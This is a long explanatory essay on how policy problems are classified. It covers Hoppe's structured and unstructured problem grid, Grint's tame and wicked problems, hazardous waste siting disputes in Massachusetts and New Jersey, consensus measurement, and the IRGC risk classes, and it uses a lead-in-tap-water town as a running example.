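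The landing was also structured only for people who accepted the goal. A taxpayer who wanted the money spent on housing disagreed with that goal, and no engineer could have settled the disagreement. Hoppe's other example, offshore oil drilling, has the same weakness, since some people would prefer to leave the oil in the ground. How to do something can be a structured problem even while people still disagree about whether to do it.

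De Kraker and Dijk say that "wicked" and "unstructured" mean different things. In their reading, Rittel and Webber were concerned with how varied people's values had become and how complex the connections in society were, while Hisschemöller and Hoppe focused on whether people agree about a particular problem. Variety and complexity make disagreement more likely, but they don't guarantee it. For example, the residents of a very diverse city may all want the same leaking sewer repaired.

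### How nuclear power changed type

Nuclear power is one of Hoppe's examples of a "U-turn" from a structured to an unstructured problem, which can happen when an established technology turns out to have harmful side effects. As long as people want more electricity and trust the engineers, choosing a reactor is a technical matter. Then some people begin to worry about accidents and radioactive waste and dispute the engineers' risk estimates. Others ask whether the country should use so much electricity. The first dispute is about knowledge and the second is about values, so the problem has moved to the opposite corner of the grid.

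The tap-water town could have a similar history. Lead pipes may have been the accepted way to bring clean water into its houses until people learned that lead harms children. The officials and companies involved may be slow to notice such a change. Hoppe and Turnbull observe that policies often become doctrine as organisations carry them out, and that these organisations then resist new questions. Both writers expect surprises and shifts in power to reopen problems that seemed settled.

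Two people can also classify the same problem differently, as Hisschemöller and Hoppe themselves did with nuclear power. Hoppe lists the Dutch nuclear power dispute of the 1980s as unstructured. Hisschemöller mentions nuclear power as a conflict between opposed values for which accommodation may work, and he says accommodation requires agreement on knowledge. They may have had different stages or parts of the dispute in mind. But Hoppe's classification implies that people with conflicting views should debate openly, while Hisschemöller's implies that leaders should compromise.

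Some of this difference arises because the axes measure agreement, which is a matter of degree. A small change in how somebody judges a problem near the middle of the grid could move it into another cell. Tuinstra and de Wit place local noise pollution among structured problems and air pollution somewhere between structured and unstructured. But people who live beside a busy airport might disagree about the noise, especially if some of them work there.

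A problem can also be a hybrid, with parts that seem to belong to different types. Nuclear power raises the questions of how to store waste safely, who should pay to close old reactors, and whether a country should use nuclear power at all. A government might try to give the first question to geologists, bargain over the second and hold a public debate on the third. This could work if people were willing to consider the questions separately, but Hoppe says that unstructured problems are hard to divide this way. Some opponents of nuclear power might refuse to discuss where to store the waste, because a safe site would make it easier to keep the reactors running.

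## What happens when a problem is treated as the wrong type?

In their 1995 article, Hisschemöller and Hoppe gave an explanation for *intractable controversies*, disputes that go on for years however much evidence the parties gather. Policymakers like to treat problems as structured, so when people disagree about both the facts and the aims, policymakers simplify the problem and leave out whatever does not fit, including things that matter to other people. Those people resist. If the policymakers respond with a more careful study of the simplified problem, they fail to address the objections, and the dispute continues.

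### The right answer to the wrong problem

Solving the wrong problem is known as an *error of the third kind*. In statistics, the first two kinds are finding an effect that isn't there and missing one that is. In 1957 the statistician A. W. Kimball wrote about a third, in which a consultant gives the right answer to the wrong problem.

Suppose the water company in the tap-water town asks a statistician whether a corrosion inhibitor lowers the average lead level. A correctly run test shows that it does. But the parents wanted to know about the twenty houses with the highest readings, where the inhibitor makes no difference. Rechecking the calculation would not reveal the mistake, which was to ask about the average.

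If policy problems are judgements people make, it is harder to see how one can be "wrong". For Hoppe, officials solve the wrong problem when the problem as they process it permanently differs from the problem as citizens experience it. He thinks the resulting controversy can spread to other policy areas and eventually endanger a whole political system.

A mismatch doesn't show which side is mistaken, though. If half the town blamed its children's headaches on a new phone mast, the council might still be right to keep working on the pipes. So a mismatch is an error of the third kind only if officials left out a concern without a good reason. People can disagree about what counts as a good reason, and therefore about whether an error has occurred.

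### Why officials simplify

A structured problem suits policymakers who, as Hoppe notes, are short of attention and have to answer for their decisions. A minister can delegate it to engineers or doctors, stop thinking about it, and point to their expertise if anyone complains.

According to Hoppe (2017), in *Heuristics for practitioners of policy design*, the advisers judge a piece of information first by whether it could harm their minister or the government. In the tap-water town, a report on corrosion is safer than a report that tenants blame the council for letting landlords neglect their houses. Hoppe also criticizes the reliance on economic analysis. Economists look outside the ministry, but they tend to see only what their models of costs and benefits can include.

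Hoppe and Turnbull compare the pull towards structured problems to gravity. One reason they give is that when several definitions of a problem are plausible, people in power choose the one closest to the problem they already wanted to solve. An official who benefits from the current definition will probably resist a better one, whereas an official who is merely overworked might welcome it.

Some simplification is necessary, because nobody can act on a problem that includes everything. Hoppe borrows three tests of a good problem definition from the policy scholar David Dery: it should fit a feasible solution, be something an organisation can act on, and offer a realistic chance of improvement. "Lead in the drinking water of rented houses" might pass these tests, while "the decline of the town" would not. But the tests favour what organisations already know how to do, so an official could use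 them to justify nearly any convenient definition.

### Hazardous waste in Massachusetts

Hisschemöller and Hoppe drew partly on disputes over where to put hazardous waste plants. In the mid-1980s the United States produced roughly fifty million tonnes of non-radioactive hazardous waste a year. Many people accepted that the waste needed treatment, but towns fought to keep the plants out.

Economists explained neighbours' objections to a plant as a sign that they hadn't been offered enough money. A plant benefits people across a whole region, while its neighbours bear most of the nuisance and danger. Suppose it is worth $10 million to the region and the neighbours would need $4 million to feel no worse off. Any payment between those amounts would leave both sides better off than if nobody built the plant.

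Massachusetts based a law on this idea in 1980. The National Academies, which advise the American government on science, trace its design to the work of Michael O'Hare, Lawrence Bacow and Debra Sanderson. The law required the developer and the host town to reach a settlement, by arbitration if necessary, that included compensation and measures to reduce the plant's impact. It also limited the grounds on which a town could exclude a plant, so residents could argue more freely about the terms than about whether to have the plant.

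Developers proposed several plants under this law in the 1980s but never got one built. In 1985 the political scientist Kent Portney published a survey of residents in five Massachusetts communities on whether compensation would change opponents' minds. Few opponents would switch, and money persuaded them less than safety measures did. Answers about hypothetical offers are weak evidence of how people would respond to real ones, especially since opponents who hope to stop a plant have a reason to say no. But the results are consistent with what happened to the proposals.

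The opponents' arguments suggest why. *Getting to Maybe* (Sandman, 1986), which began as a report for New Jersey's siting commission, lists several. Some people thought industry could reduce or recycle its waste and so need no new plants. Others wanted to wait for better technology, or distrusted a particular developer. Rural residents said they had not produced the waste, while city residents said they had suffered enough pollution already. A payment might satisfy the rural and city residents, but it does not address the objection that the plant is unnecessary.

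Sandman also defends the residents' distrust of experts. The experts generally worked for organisations that wanted reassuring answers, so a resident could reasonably doubt them without knowing any chemistry. Even honest experts could not settle how much risk was too much. Sandman says people put that question in technical language but cannot answer it by technical methods. The parties therefore disagreed about knowledge as well as values, and the law had made bargaining the main way to resolve the dispute.

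New Jersey relied more on authority. Its law let the state override local objections and take land by compulsory purchase. Many observers thought a town could still block a plant through the courts, protests and political pressure. Like the state that relied heavily on negotiation, New Jersey never sited a plant.

Hisschemöller and Hoppe would expect this, but there is a simpler explanation. Perhaps hardly anyone wants to live beside hazardous waste, and both states left the neighbours with enough power to stop it. To tell the explanations apart, a researcher would need to find a state that let residents question the need for a plant before it chose a site, and see whether they accepted one. Sandman recommended part of this approach. He wanted officials to admit that a town could probably stop a plant, because people fear a risk much less when they choose it. He cites a finding that people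 accept voluntary risks a thousand times greater than imposed ones. But New Jersey never followed most of his advice, so its failure is weak evidence of whether the advice would have worked.

By 1985 mediators had helped settle scores of complex environmental disputes in the United States, so the Massachusetts case does not show that negotiation is useless in such disputes. In a foreword to Sandman's article, the environmentalist James Lanard suggests terms that go beyond cash. A developer could pay for the town to hire its own experts, let residents inspect the plant without warning, and clean up older factories nearby so that total pollution falls. These terms would give residents some control over the danger, whereas cash alone would only compensate them for accepting it. Much of the trouble in Massachusetts may therefore have arisen because the parties thought they were negotiating about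 money.

Calling the outcome a failure also takes the state's side. If industry could have cut its waste enough to make the plants unnecessary, the residents who blocked them may have saved everyone the expense of building them.

### Simplifications that succeed

Hisschemöller and Hoppe's explanation works only if the people whose concerns officials ignore can resist. Towns in Massachusetts had lawyers and elected representatives. Where opponents are weaker or less organised, policymakers can treat a disputed problem as technical and get what they want.

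Hoppe gives European integration as an example. Its founders began in the 1950s with coal and steel, and officials spent much of the following decades on tariffs and common standards. They could make progress on these without asking voters how far their countries should merge. This approach worked for a long time, although voters in France and the Netherlands rejected a proposed European constitution in 2005. Hoppe's other example is the World Bank's work in Indonesia, where experts treated development largely as a technical problem. Villagers who saw it differently probably had fewer ways to stop a project than a Massachusetts town.

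A lack of controversy is therefore poor evidence that officials chose the right problem. This makes the theory hard to test, because its defenders could count a long dispute as proof of a wrong definition and a quiet outcome as proof that somebody suppressed the dispute. They can avoid this by making predictions in advance. For example, they could predict that a council that ignores a concern will face lasting opposition if the people who hold it can afford to sue, but not if they can't.

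Defenders of this claim also have to show that treating the problem as simpler than it was caused the controversy. Officials are most tempted to simplify very deep disagreements, which might last just as long if officials described them accurately. People still argue about abortion in countries where nobody thinks it is a technical question.

### Treating a settled question as open

Hisschemöller and Hoppe were mainly worried about officials who close a question too early. People can also keep a question open after there is good reason to consider it settled, and some benefit from doing so. Once chemists have traced the lead in the tap-water town to the pipes, a landlord who would have to pay for new ones gains from every further round of tests. Tobacco companies kept such a question open for decades by disputing the evidence that smoking causes cancer.

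Hoppe and Turnbull describe how radical and populist politicians attack settled definitions of problems by calling the facts biased or invented, the values unjust, or the comparison between the two illogical. A politician who succeeds can make a structured problem unstructured without discovering anything new about it.

Hoppe and Turnbull understand why other politicians resist, since getting a majority to accept any definition takes a lot of work. But they warn against defending an agreed definition at all costs. People often feel that something is wrong before they can explain it, and at that stage a real problem can sound much like a baseless complaint. A mother who says "the water isn't right" may be repeating a rumour, or she may be the first person to notice lead in it.

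It is hard to guard against both errors at once. A rule that lets anyone reopen a question helps both the mother and the landlord. The council could ask each of them what evidence would change their mind. The mother might accept a test by a laboratory she trusts, whereas a landlord who is stalling will struggle to name any result he would accept. The council can also reduce the reward for delay, for example by making landlords pay for filters until testing is finished.

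### How to structure a problem

Hisschemöller and Hoppe's remedy for closing questions too early is *problem structuring*, which means working with people who see a problem differently to decide which problem to solve. Coastal Wiki's water management article *Problem structuring in decision-making processes* describes it as an attempt to integrate the most divergent views of a situation. The participants look for a problem before looking for a solution.

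Hoppe later turned this into rules of thumb for officials, such as treating every problem as unstructured at first and preferring a rough solution to the right problem over a polished solution to the wrong one. He thinks officials should spend up to a third or even half of their analysis and design time on finding the right problem.

The rules are based on the political scientist Hugh Heclo's distinction between *puzzling*, which is working out what is going on and what might help, and *powering*, which is fighting for enough support to act. Hoppe thinks every policy needs both, although many analysts think the fighting spoils their work. A clever plan does nothing without political backing, and politicians need some idea of what to do with their power. He advises officials to expect to alternate between the two.

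Hoppe divides the work into four steps, and warns that in practice they overlap and people often have to go back.

**Sensing.** Officials begin by asking why people find the situation a mess. Hoppe's main rule is to know the public's starting point. Much of the information that reaches a ministry comes from other parts of government, such as audits and evaluations, so officials have to look for outside sources deliberately. They should combine statistics with people's stories, particularly when government causes the trouble. Official figures may not show a chronically ill person's struggle with the rules for getting subsidised medicine, and somebody has to collect such cases before policymakers notice. Hoppe doesn't think opinion polls are enough, because public opinion changes quickly and is easy to manipulate. He prefers to follow a debate through the courts, the media, science, religious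 groups, business and government. If the same argument appears in several of these places at once, it probably matters to many people.

**Categorising.** Next, officials ask how the situation falls short of a better one. They try out several descriptions without committing to any. In the tap-water town, they might describe the lead as a fault in the pipes, then as a failure to regulate landlords, then as an effect of selling the water company. Each description suggests different causes and people to involve. Experts can build a model of the causes, but Hoppe wants officials to treat each model as an experiment with one way of seeing the problem. He would have residents and other interested people help build it where possible. They might point out to a chemist that the corrosion model leaves out the fittings that landlords install.

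**Decomposing.** Officials then ask which gaps somebody could close, and divide the problem into parts. Hoppe divides drug addiction into crime, the health of people who use drugs, and the neighbourhood, which includes how to keep treatment centres away from schools and stations. People who disagree about drugs will also disagree about how to divide the problem, since someone who thinks addiction is an illness may not want a separate part for punishment. Hoppe suggests workshops, simulations or even mock trials in which each side attacks the other's most important assumptions. The assumptions that survive these attacks can go into the policy.

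Officials also have to check whether the people affected can and will do what the policy requires. Hoppe calls this *backward mapping*, because it starts from the people at the end of the process and works back to the goal. When the Netherlands introduced competition in health insurance, policymakers greatly overestimated how willing and able people were to shop around for a cheaper plan, a mistake they might have avoided by talking to a few ordinary customers.

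In the final step, defining, somebody has to choose which problem the government will work on. Hoppe requires that the chosen parts be solvable and that solving them do enough about the original mess to be worth the effort. Analysts can help by scoring the options on several criteria, but Hoppe says handbooks describe this more often than governments do it. The choice remains political, and at some point politicians have to end the discussion and take responsibility for a decision. For parts that nobody can solve, they may adopt a largely symbolic policy, which Hoppe defends as a possible way to keep the debate alive. Such a policy can also end the debate without any action, so residents would be wise to ask when the council will return to the subject.

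### Who runs the process?

The steps would probably have improved the Massachusetts law. If officials had begun by asking why residents were unhappy, they would soon have heard that some residents doubted the need for a plant. They could then have discussed how much waste industry would produce before anyone proposed a site. But the state would have had to accept that it might not get a plant.

The remedy has a serious weakness. If people in power usually pick the definition of a problem closest to what they already want, as Hoppe and Turnbull say, they can do the same at the end of a problem-structuring process. They can also choose whom to invite. The process can show them more definitions and make those definitions embarrassing to ignore, but it can't make an unwilling government change its mind.

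Coastal Wiki reports a similar limit from case-study research. Problem structuring seemed useful mainly where the organisers were open to any definition of the problem and worked with organised stakeholders rather than the general public. So it may work best for officials who were already unlikely to treat a problem as the wrong type. Relying on organised stakeholders would also exclude many people in the tap-water town, because tenants who don't belong to a tenants' group may have nobody to speak for them.

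According to the article, the ideal result is "negotiated knowledge", which people both agree on and have good grounds to believe. But a group can easily agree on something without good grounds. Tired participants might agree to blame the solder because nobody who sells it is there to object. The town therefore still needs a chemist who can tell the group when it is wrong.

In *Governance of energy transitions*, Valkenburg and Cotella criticize governments for confusing bringing in more kinds of knowledge with bringing in more people. A council that invited 200 residents but asked them only about pipes would learn little. A council that read excellent research on tenants but didn't involve any might learn a lot, but have trouble getting anyone to accept its decision.

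### Does matching the procedure to the problem work?

Hisschemöller and Hoppe's argument implies that governments would do better if they matched their procedures to the type of problem they face. The evidence for this is thin. Hoppe wrote in 2017 that there had been "precious little empirical research" into whole processes of policy design, from the first instructions to the final vote. His rules draw on studies of how officials work, but those studies do not compare officials who followed the rules with officials who did not. Valkenburg and Cotella also match ways of governing to situations, based on how much is still open to negotiation and how many people can take part. Their paper is conceptual and does not test whether the matches lead to better results.

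The Massachusetts and New Jersey cases are more informative, because the two states had a similar problem but used different procedures. But the cases show at most that those two procedures failed. They don't show that problem structuring would have succeeded, because neither state tried it.

Simply comparing expert decisions with public debates would be misleading, because governments tend to leave easy problems to experts and hold public debates on the hard ones. Decisions by experts would therefore look faster and more popular even if the procedure made no difference. Researchers would have to compare similar disputes that governments handled differently. They would also have to classify each dispute before learning how it ended, or they would be tempted to call every long quarrel unstructured.

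Daviter argues that a more systematic assessment should examine the different dimensions of wicked problems instead of treating them as a single type. A researcher could then compare waste plants where residents disputed the need with those where they disputed only the price, to see whether compensation worked better in the second group. The researcher would still have to define success, which could mean that a plant opens on time, even if residents have given up protesting, or that residents still accept it ten years later.

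Until somebody does this research, the best argument for problem structuring is that a delay can do less harm than fixing the wrong thing. The tap-water council can hand out filters while it spends a month asking residents what they think is wrong. If it instead spends the money on 300 new pipes and then learns that the lead came from the fittings, it may not be able to afford the right repair. The argument is much weaker when a month's delay would do serious harm and the council could easily reverse its first decision.

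## Can anyone tell which type a problem is?

A council that wants to match its procedure to its problem first has to work out which type of problem it has. In the tap-water town, it would need to separate disagreements about the source of the lead from disagreements about what to do, then decide whom to ask and how much agreement is enough, all with little help from the grid.

### Can people separate facts from values?

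Hoppe concedes two objections to the axes. The first is that observation is *theory-laden*, meaning that what people see depends partly on the concepts they already have. For example, a chemist who reads a lead level off an instrument relies on a theory of how the instrument works. The second is that a policy problem combines a fact with a standard, so people rarely encounter the two separately. Someone who says "the water is unsafe" is both reporting a lead level and judging it unacceptable.

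The first objection is weaker than it seems, because a theory is not a value. Two chemists who want different things for the town can trust the same instrument and get the same reading. Values matter when a chemist has to decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose she thinks it 80 per cent likely that the lead comes from the pipes. If she wrongly blames the pipes, the town wastes money on digging, but if she keeps quiet and the pipes are the source, children go on drinking lead. Whether 80 per cent is enough depends on which mistake is worse, and she can't settle that with chemistry. She could report the figure and leave the choice to the council, but she has already made smaller choices of the same kind, such as how many taps to sample.

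Hoppe replies that people draw the line between facts and values in practice, whatever philosophers think of it. They defend a factual claim by appealing to truth and honesty, and a value by appealing to goodness, justice or usefulness. Experts also agree more about how to test factual claims than about how to test ethical ones. Above all, modern institutions depend on the distinction. Scientists present their work as measured and peer-reviewed and leave decisions to politicians, while civil servants say they only carry out what elected politicians decide. Hoppe considers the line neither clear nor fixed, and officials and experts renegotiate it almost daily, which scholars call *boundary work*.

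This reply shows that the axes match a division of labour that governments use, but not that governments put the line in the right place. If the water company persuades the council that "how much lead is safe?" is a question for chemists, a dispute about how cautious to be disappears from the value axis, and the problem looks more structured even though nobody has changed their mind.

The council can still roughly separate disagreements about knowledge from disagreements about values by asking residents conditional questions, such as "If tests traced the lead to the pipes, would you want the company to replace them?" Tests alone will not win over a resident who says no. Keith Grint (2022) uses similar reasoning in *Wicked problems in the Age of Uncertainty* to argue against the hope that computing power will tame wicked problems. Even if artificial intelligence showed people how to curb world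 hunger, they would still have to decide whether they had the right to force farmers to change their practices.

The answers on the two axes may still influence each other. A homeowner who would have to pay for half a pipe has a reason to doubt the pipe theory. If the council offered to pay, agreement on knowledge might rise without any new evidence.

### Agreement is not certainty

People can agree on something false. The philosopher Peter Vickers, in *Should we really believe scientific facts will last forever*, notes that astronomers once believed the Sun went round the Earth, and that nineteenth-century scientists thought skull shape could reveal a person's mental strengths. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, points out that researchers may agree because they share a bias or are fighting a common opponent. Miller thinks a consensus probably rests on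 knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation of it. If ten chemists with different employers and methods all blame the pipes, the best explanation is probably that they are right. If all ten work for a firm that sells new pipes, the firm's interest in selling them could also explain the agreement and would have to be ruled out.

People can also agree that something is likely without being certain of it. If ten chemists each give the pipe theory a 60 per cent chance of being right, they agree completely, but none of them would risk the town's budget on it. And people can dispute a strongly supported claim. Grint notes that some national leaders reject the facts of climate change even though about 95 per cent of the science supports one interpretation.

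Thompson and Tuden, Ezrahi, and Tuinstra and de Wit all measure agreement on their knowledge axes, while Douglas and Wildavsky measure certainty. The management scholar Ralph Stacey also measures certainty, in a matrix that has agreement on its other axis. Brenda Zimmerman, in *Ralph Stacey's Agreement & Certainty Matrix*, explains that an issue is close to certainty when people can determine what causes what, usually because they have faced a very similar issue before. (Stacey later went in a different direction and no longer wanted his name on the matrix, according to the University of Waterloo's *Complex problems*.)

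Other writers switch between agreement and certainty. MDWiki describes Thompson's axis as whether causes are clear or uncertain, which changes the question from shared beliefs to certainty. Hoppe first says that anyone defining a problem must consider how far politicians, scientists, the media and the public accept the facts, but then builds the grid on how certain policymakers are. Hoppe and Turnbull place certainty "among people participating in processing a problem", which brings it close to agreement again. When Hoppe explains the axis to practitioners, certainty means how far "we can trust" the available knowledge, which could mean how far people do trust it or how far they should.

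Which measure is better depends on what the council wants to know. It needs to know what residents believe, even if they are mistaken, to predict whether they will fight a plan to replace the pipes, and how good the evidence is to predict whether new pipes will remove the lead. A council that recorded only agreement might replace the pipes with everyone's support and find that the lead remained, while one that recorded only the strength of the evidence might be right about the pipes but lose the next election because residents opposed the plan.

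Very high agreement can sometimes substitute for certainty. *What is future-proof science?* proposes that a scientific claim will last if the relevant community is large, international and diverse, and at least 95 per cent of its members would call the claim a scientific fact. It says that no claim meeting this standard has ever been overturned. This is hard to check because nobody surveyed most past scientists, but the standard is strict enough to exclude many claims that scientists once widely accepted and later rejected.

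The test is of limited use to a council, though. "Lead pipes can contaminate drinking water" would probably pass, but "The lead in this town comes from its pipes" could not, because only a handful of people have ever studied the question. Policy problems often depend on local claims like this, and the council can't wait for a large international community to study them.

### Whose agreement, and how much?

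Grint argues that whether a problem is tame depends on who is looking at it. Heart surgery is tame for surgeons, who do it routinely, and wicked for most other people, who don't know how. But Grint confuses being able to solve a problem with agreeing about it. A patient who can't operate may accept that the surgeon can, and wants the same result, so in Hoppe's terms they have a structured problem. Cases are harder when the public doubts what the experts believe.

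Suppose the council surveys independent water experts and the town's residents. It finds that 85 per cent of the experts and 55 per cent of the residents accept that the lead comes from the old pipes. It also finds that 70 per cent of the residents want every lead pipe replaced, even if water bills rise. The council counts a claim or an aim as agreed when the share who accept it reaches some cut-off. It uses the residents' answers for the aim, but it could use either group's for the cause.

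| Cut-off | Type, using experts' view of the cause | Type, using residents' view of the cause |
|---|---|---|
| **50%** | Structured | Structured |
| **60%** | Structured | Moderately structured, ends agreed |
| **75%** | Moderately structured, means agreed | Unstructured |
| **90%** | Unstructured | Unstructured |

With a cut-off of 60 per cent, the problem is structured, because 85 per cent of the experts agree on the cause and 70 per cent of the residents agree on the aim. At 75 per cent, the experts still agree on the cause, but the residents no longer agree on the aim. At 90 per cent, there is no agreement on either. If the council uses the residents' view of the cause instead of the experts', only 55 per cent agree on it, so even with a cut-off of 60 per cent the knowledge is in dispute, although the aim is still agreed.

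One survey therefore yields all four types. Hisschemöller pairs each type with a procedure, so the council could use the same figures to justify leaving the matter to engineers, bargaining with organised groups, arranging private talks between leaders or holding an open public debate.

The council rules out one of the two middle types when it chooses whose view of the cause to use. The experts' 85 per cent is higher than the 70 per cent who share the aim, so no single cut-off can produce "ends agreed" in the experts' column. "Means agreed" is impossible in the residents' column because their 55 per cent is lower than 70. The cut-off only determines how much disagreement the council will overlook.

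None of the grids described so far has a numerical cut-off. Hoppe calls a problem structured when policymakers see "unanimity or near consensus" on the norms, which would exclude a problem where 30 per cent of residents reject the aim. But a very strict standard would make almost every public question unstructured, since someone nearly always objects.

The percentages also hide things the council would want to know:

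- The 45 per cent of residents who don't accept the pipe theory may reject it, or they may just be unsure.
- The 30 per cent who don't share the aim may be mildly reluctant or ready to sue.
- Somewhere between 25 and 55 per cent of residents both blame the pipes and want them replaced, depending on how far the two groups overlap. At a cut-off of 50 per cent the problem counts as structured, even though as few as a quarter of the residents may hold both views.

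The wording of the questions matters as much as the arithmetic. If the survey had asked whether residents want safe water, nearly everyone would have said yes, and the aim would have passed at any cut-off in the table. More people agree with a vague aim than with a specific one, but the vague aim leaves out the cost, which may be what people disagree about.

Experts can also get stuck on the wording of a question. Coda Story describes a trial survey of academics that led to an argument about whether grass really has a colour or only reflects light of certain wavelengths. The question was so theoretical that the answers were nearly useless as a measure of consensus. Vickers, who wants to set up an institute to measure scientific agreement, was encouraged by the high response rate and concluded that the next question should be more straightforward.

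### Classifying is a political act

A councillor who wants the engineers to decide could ask the experts and set the cut-off for agreement at 60 per cent. One who wants to stop the work could set it at 90. Neither needs to lie about the figures. Even a councillor with no preference has to choose a column and a row for the problem, and that choice affects who gets a say.

Grint (2005), in *Problems, problems, problems*, describes the same kind of choice in government and war. Besides tame and wicked problems, Grint identifies *critical problems*, crises that seem to leave almost no time to decide. Each type goes with a form of authority. Managers apply a known process to a tame problem, leaders ask questions and get people to work together on a wicked one, and commanders give orders in a crisis. Grint thinks decision-makers often start with the style they prefer and describe the situation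 so that others will accept that style, whereas many theories of leadership assume that people analyse the situation first and then choose the style that fits.

Grint's main example is the invasion of Iraq in 2003. George W. Bush and Tony Blair could not have justified an invasion by describing Iraq as a tame or a wicked problem, because neither calls for force. Claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, some of which it could use within 45 minutes, let them insist that there was no time for debate. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President Kennedy and his military advisers disagreed about what kind of problem the missiles were. The advisers pressed for instant answers, but Kennedy kept putting questions to his civilian staff that took time to consider.

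Leaders don't always control how a problem is labelled. In 1979 the British prime minister, James Callaghan, came home from a conference during a wave of public-service strikes and told reporters he doubted that other people in the world would see "mounting chaos". The *Sun* newspaper turned this into the headline "Crisis – what Crisis?", and his party lost the next election.

Grint goes too far when he writes that people will probably never know whether Iraq had the weapons. Searchers found none after the invasion, which is good evidence that Iraq did not have them. Bush and Blair's description was persuasive for a while, but it was wrong.

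The effect of a label also depends on what people associate with it. Grint expects leaders who call a problem wicked to slow down and involve others. Bacchi, drawing on the political scientist Marlon Barbehön, warns that the word can have the opposite effect. People who think of wicked problems as naturally urgent may accept quick solutions, sometimes sacrificing democratic procedures. Those who think such problems can never be solved may leave them to managers indefinitely. Calling a problem tame also has a drawback, because the work becomes routine and people stop questioning it.

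### Using a rough classification

A defender of the grid can accept all this and still classify problems, because the council has to use some procedure. If it hands the lead problem to its engineers without discussion, it has treated the problem as structured without telling anyone. If it states its classification openly, the tenants can at least object. The council can also limit its own discretion by choosing the questions and cut-offs before it sees any answers, and by publishing the percentages along with the type.

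Zimmerman describes a non-profit organisation whose board and staff found rough sorting useful. She and a colleague had spent a year with the board, which made simple issues complicated and dropped some fundamental ones. The staff had begun to oversimplify. At a retreat, board and staff split into five groups and sorted the past year's issues into simple, complicated and complex. The groups hardly disagreed. When they compared each issue with how they had handled it, some people started laughing because they had used simple approaches for complex problems and vice versa. They then sorted the coming year's issues, again with little disagreement, and began to wonder whether they had agreed too quickly.

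This is one anecdote, told by someone who was teaching the method. The participants all belonged to the same organisation, so they had more in common than the residents of a town do, and their three categories didn't separate disputes about facts from disputes about aims. But the sorting got them to examine procedures they had taken for granted, and they didn't need precise measurements to do so.

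The tap-water council could be fairly confident of its problem's type if every reasonable choice of column and cut-off in its survey gave the same one. Here the types differ because experts are much more convinced than residents that the pipes are to blame. Before settling on a type, the council could find out why. If residents distrust the water company's laboratory, the council could let them choose another one. If the new results persuade them, the figures in the two columns will move closer together, and the council can classify the problem again.

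This defence works only if officials can revise the classification before it does much harm. A council that wrongly opens a public debate about its pipes can close it a month later and send in the engineers, but Bush and Blair could not undo an invasion. Officials therefore need much better evidence for a classification that would let them do something irreversible than for one that would commit them to more discussion.

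## How do the IRGC risk classes compare?

Regulators who deal with food, chemicals or power plants often use a typology that sorts risks, rather than policy problems, into four classes: simple, complex, uncertain and ambiguous. It comes from the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a non-profit organisation that advises governments and companies on risk. A team led by the German sociologist Ortwin Renn set it out in a 2005 white paper, *Risk Governance – Towards an Integrative Approach*, which IRGC still lists as the original version of its framework. In a revised introduction, IRGC (2017) kept the four classes but changed the definition of "ambiguous".

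### Four classes of risk

A *simple* risk has a well-understood cause and an uncontroversial remedy. Car accidents kill many people, but IRGC counts them as simple because hardly anyone objects to measures such as compulsory seat belts. A *complex* risk has causes that are hard to identify and measure, like those of a blackout spreading through a large electricity grid. IRGC thinks expert research can normally handle such risks. With an *uncertain* risk, the data are missing or poor, as when someone releases a new organism before anyone has fully studied it.

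An *ambiguous* risk is one that people see differently, often because their values or interests conflict. The white paper defined ambiguity as the existence of several legitimate interpretations of the same data, and divided it into two forms. In *interpretative ambiguity*, people disagree about what a result means. If a phone's radiation changes brain activity, one scientist might call that an injury and another a harmless response. In *normative ambiguity*, people agree about the effect but disagree about whether it is tolerable, as often happens with noise.

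Each class has its own form of discussion, participants and management strategy.

| Class | Form of discussion (2005 white paper) | Who takes part | Strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Simple** | Instrumental: find the cheapest measure that works | Regulators and industry experts | Use a routine measure, such as a standard regulation |
| **Complex** | Epistemological: work out what the evidence supports | The same people, plus outside scientists | Act on the best scientific models and build in safety margins |
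| **Uncertain** | Reflective: decide how much caution is worth its cost | All of these, plus the people affected | Avoid irreversible steps and prepare for surprises |
| **Ambiguous** | Participative: argue openly about beliefs and values | All of these, plus the wider public | Build tolerance and try to reconcile conflicting views |

In the tap-water town, 300 known lead pipes would be a simple risk. If the engineer, the chemist and the plumber each blamed a different source, the risk would be complex, and the water company would bring in outside scientists. The corrosion inhibitor could be an uncertain risk if nobody had studied the effects of drinking it for decades. The town might reject a harmless chemical and leave lead in the water, or it might add a harmful one. Scientists can't determine from chemistry alone which mistake is worse, which is a good reason to involve the households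 that would suffer from either.

IRGC also distinguishes between acting on the source of a risk and protecting the people exposed to it. The town could try the inhibitor in one district, with the option to stop at any time, and keep filters ready for every household. Hoppe's grid has no axis for reversibility, so it gives no reason to prefer this to treating the whole town at once.

After classifying a risk, IRGC asks whether it is acceptable, tolerable or intolerable. Acceptable risks need no formal action, tolerable ones need measures to reduce them, and intolerable ones should be avoided. People who buy internet-connected devices mostly accept the risk of hacking for convenience, although IRGC describes the balance of risk and benefit as very complex. A risk can therefore be hard to analyse without requiring a government decision.

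### Fitting the classes on to the grid

The four classes look as though they should match the four types of problem, but only the simplest cases line up well.

| Type of problem | Nearest IRGC class | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Structured** | Simple | A complex risk can also be a structured problem if everyone trusts the experts to work it out |
| **Moderately structured, ends agreed** | Complex or uncertain | One type covers two classes, which have different participants |
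| **Moderately structured, means agreed** | Ambiguous | IRGC has no separate class for settled facts and disputed values |
| **Unstructured** | Ambiguous, usually with complexity or uncertainty | It shares a class with the type above |

The IRGC usefully separates complexity from uncertainty, which Hoppe's grid puts in the same cell. If research will probably find the source of the lead in time, the town should pay for the research. If it won't, the town has to act without knowing the source and protect itself against being wrong.

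Complex and uncertain risks are hard to tell apart in advance, though. According to the white paper, uncertainty often results from complexity that researchers have not managed to reduce, so the town may have to try the research to learn which class its risk belongs in. It could treat the lead as a complex risk at first and set a date for reclassifying it as uncertain if the chemists still have no answer.

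The ambiguous class causes more trouble because it combines disputes over evidence with disputes over values. IRGC's example is genetically modified crops in Europe. Many Europeans distrusted the safety evidence, which came from the companies selling the crops, and many also doubted that the crops had lasting benefits. Tests by an independent laboratory might reassure some people who distrusted the companies, but they would not reassure anyone who thinks it is wrong to alter plants in this way even if the result is safe.

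The 2017 wording makes the class even broader, because ambiguity now results from "divergent perspectives on the risk", including its likelihood and severity. The 2005 definition required people to interpret the same data differently, but merely disagreeing about how likely an accident is could now count as ambiguity. A regulator might then arrange a public debate about a question that an experiment could settle.

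Hoppe adds to the confusion by using "ambiguity" only for disagreement about norms, so a problem Hoppe calls ambiguous can have completely settled facts. The IRGC, by contrast, may call a risk ambiguous when all the facts about it are disputed.
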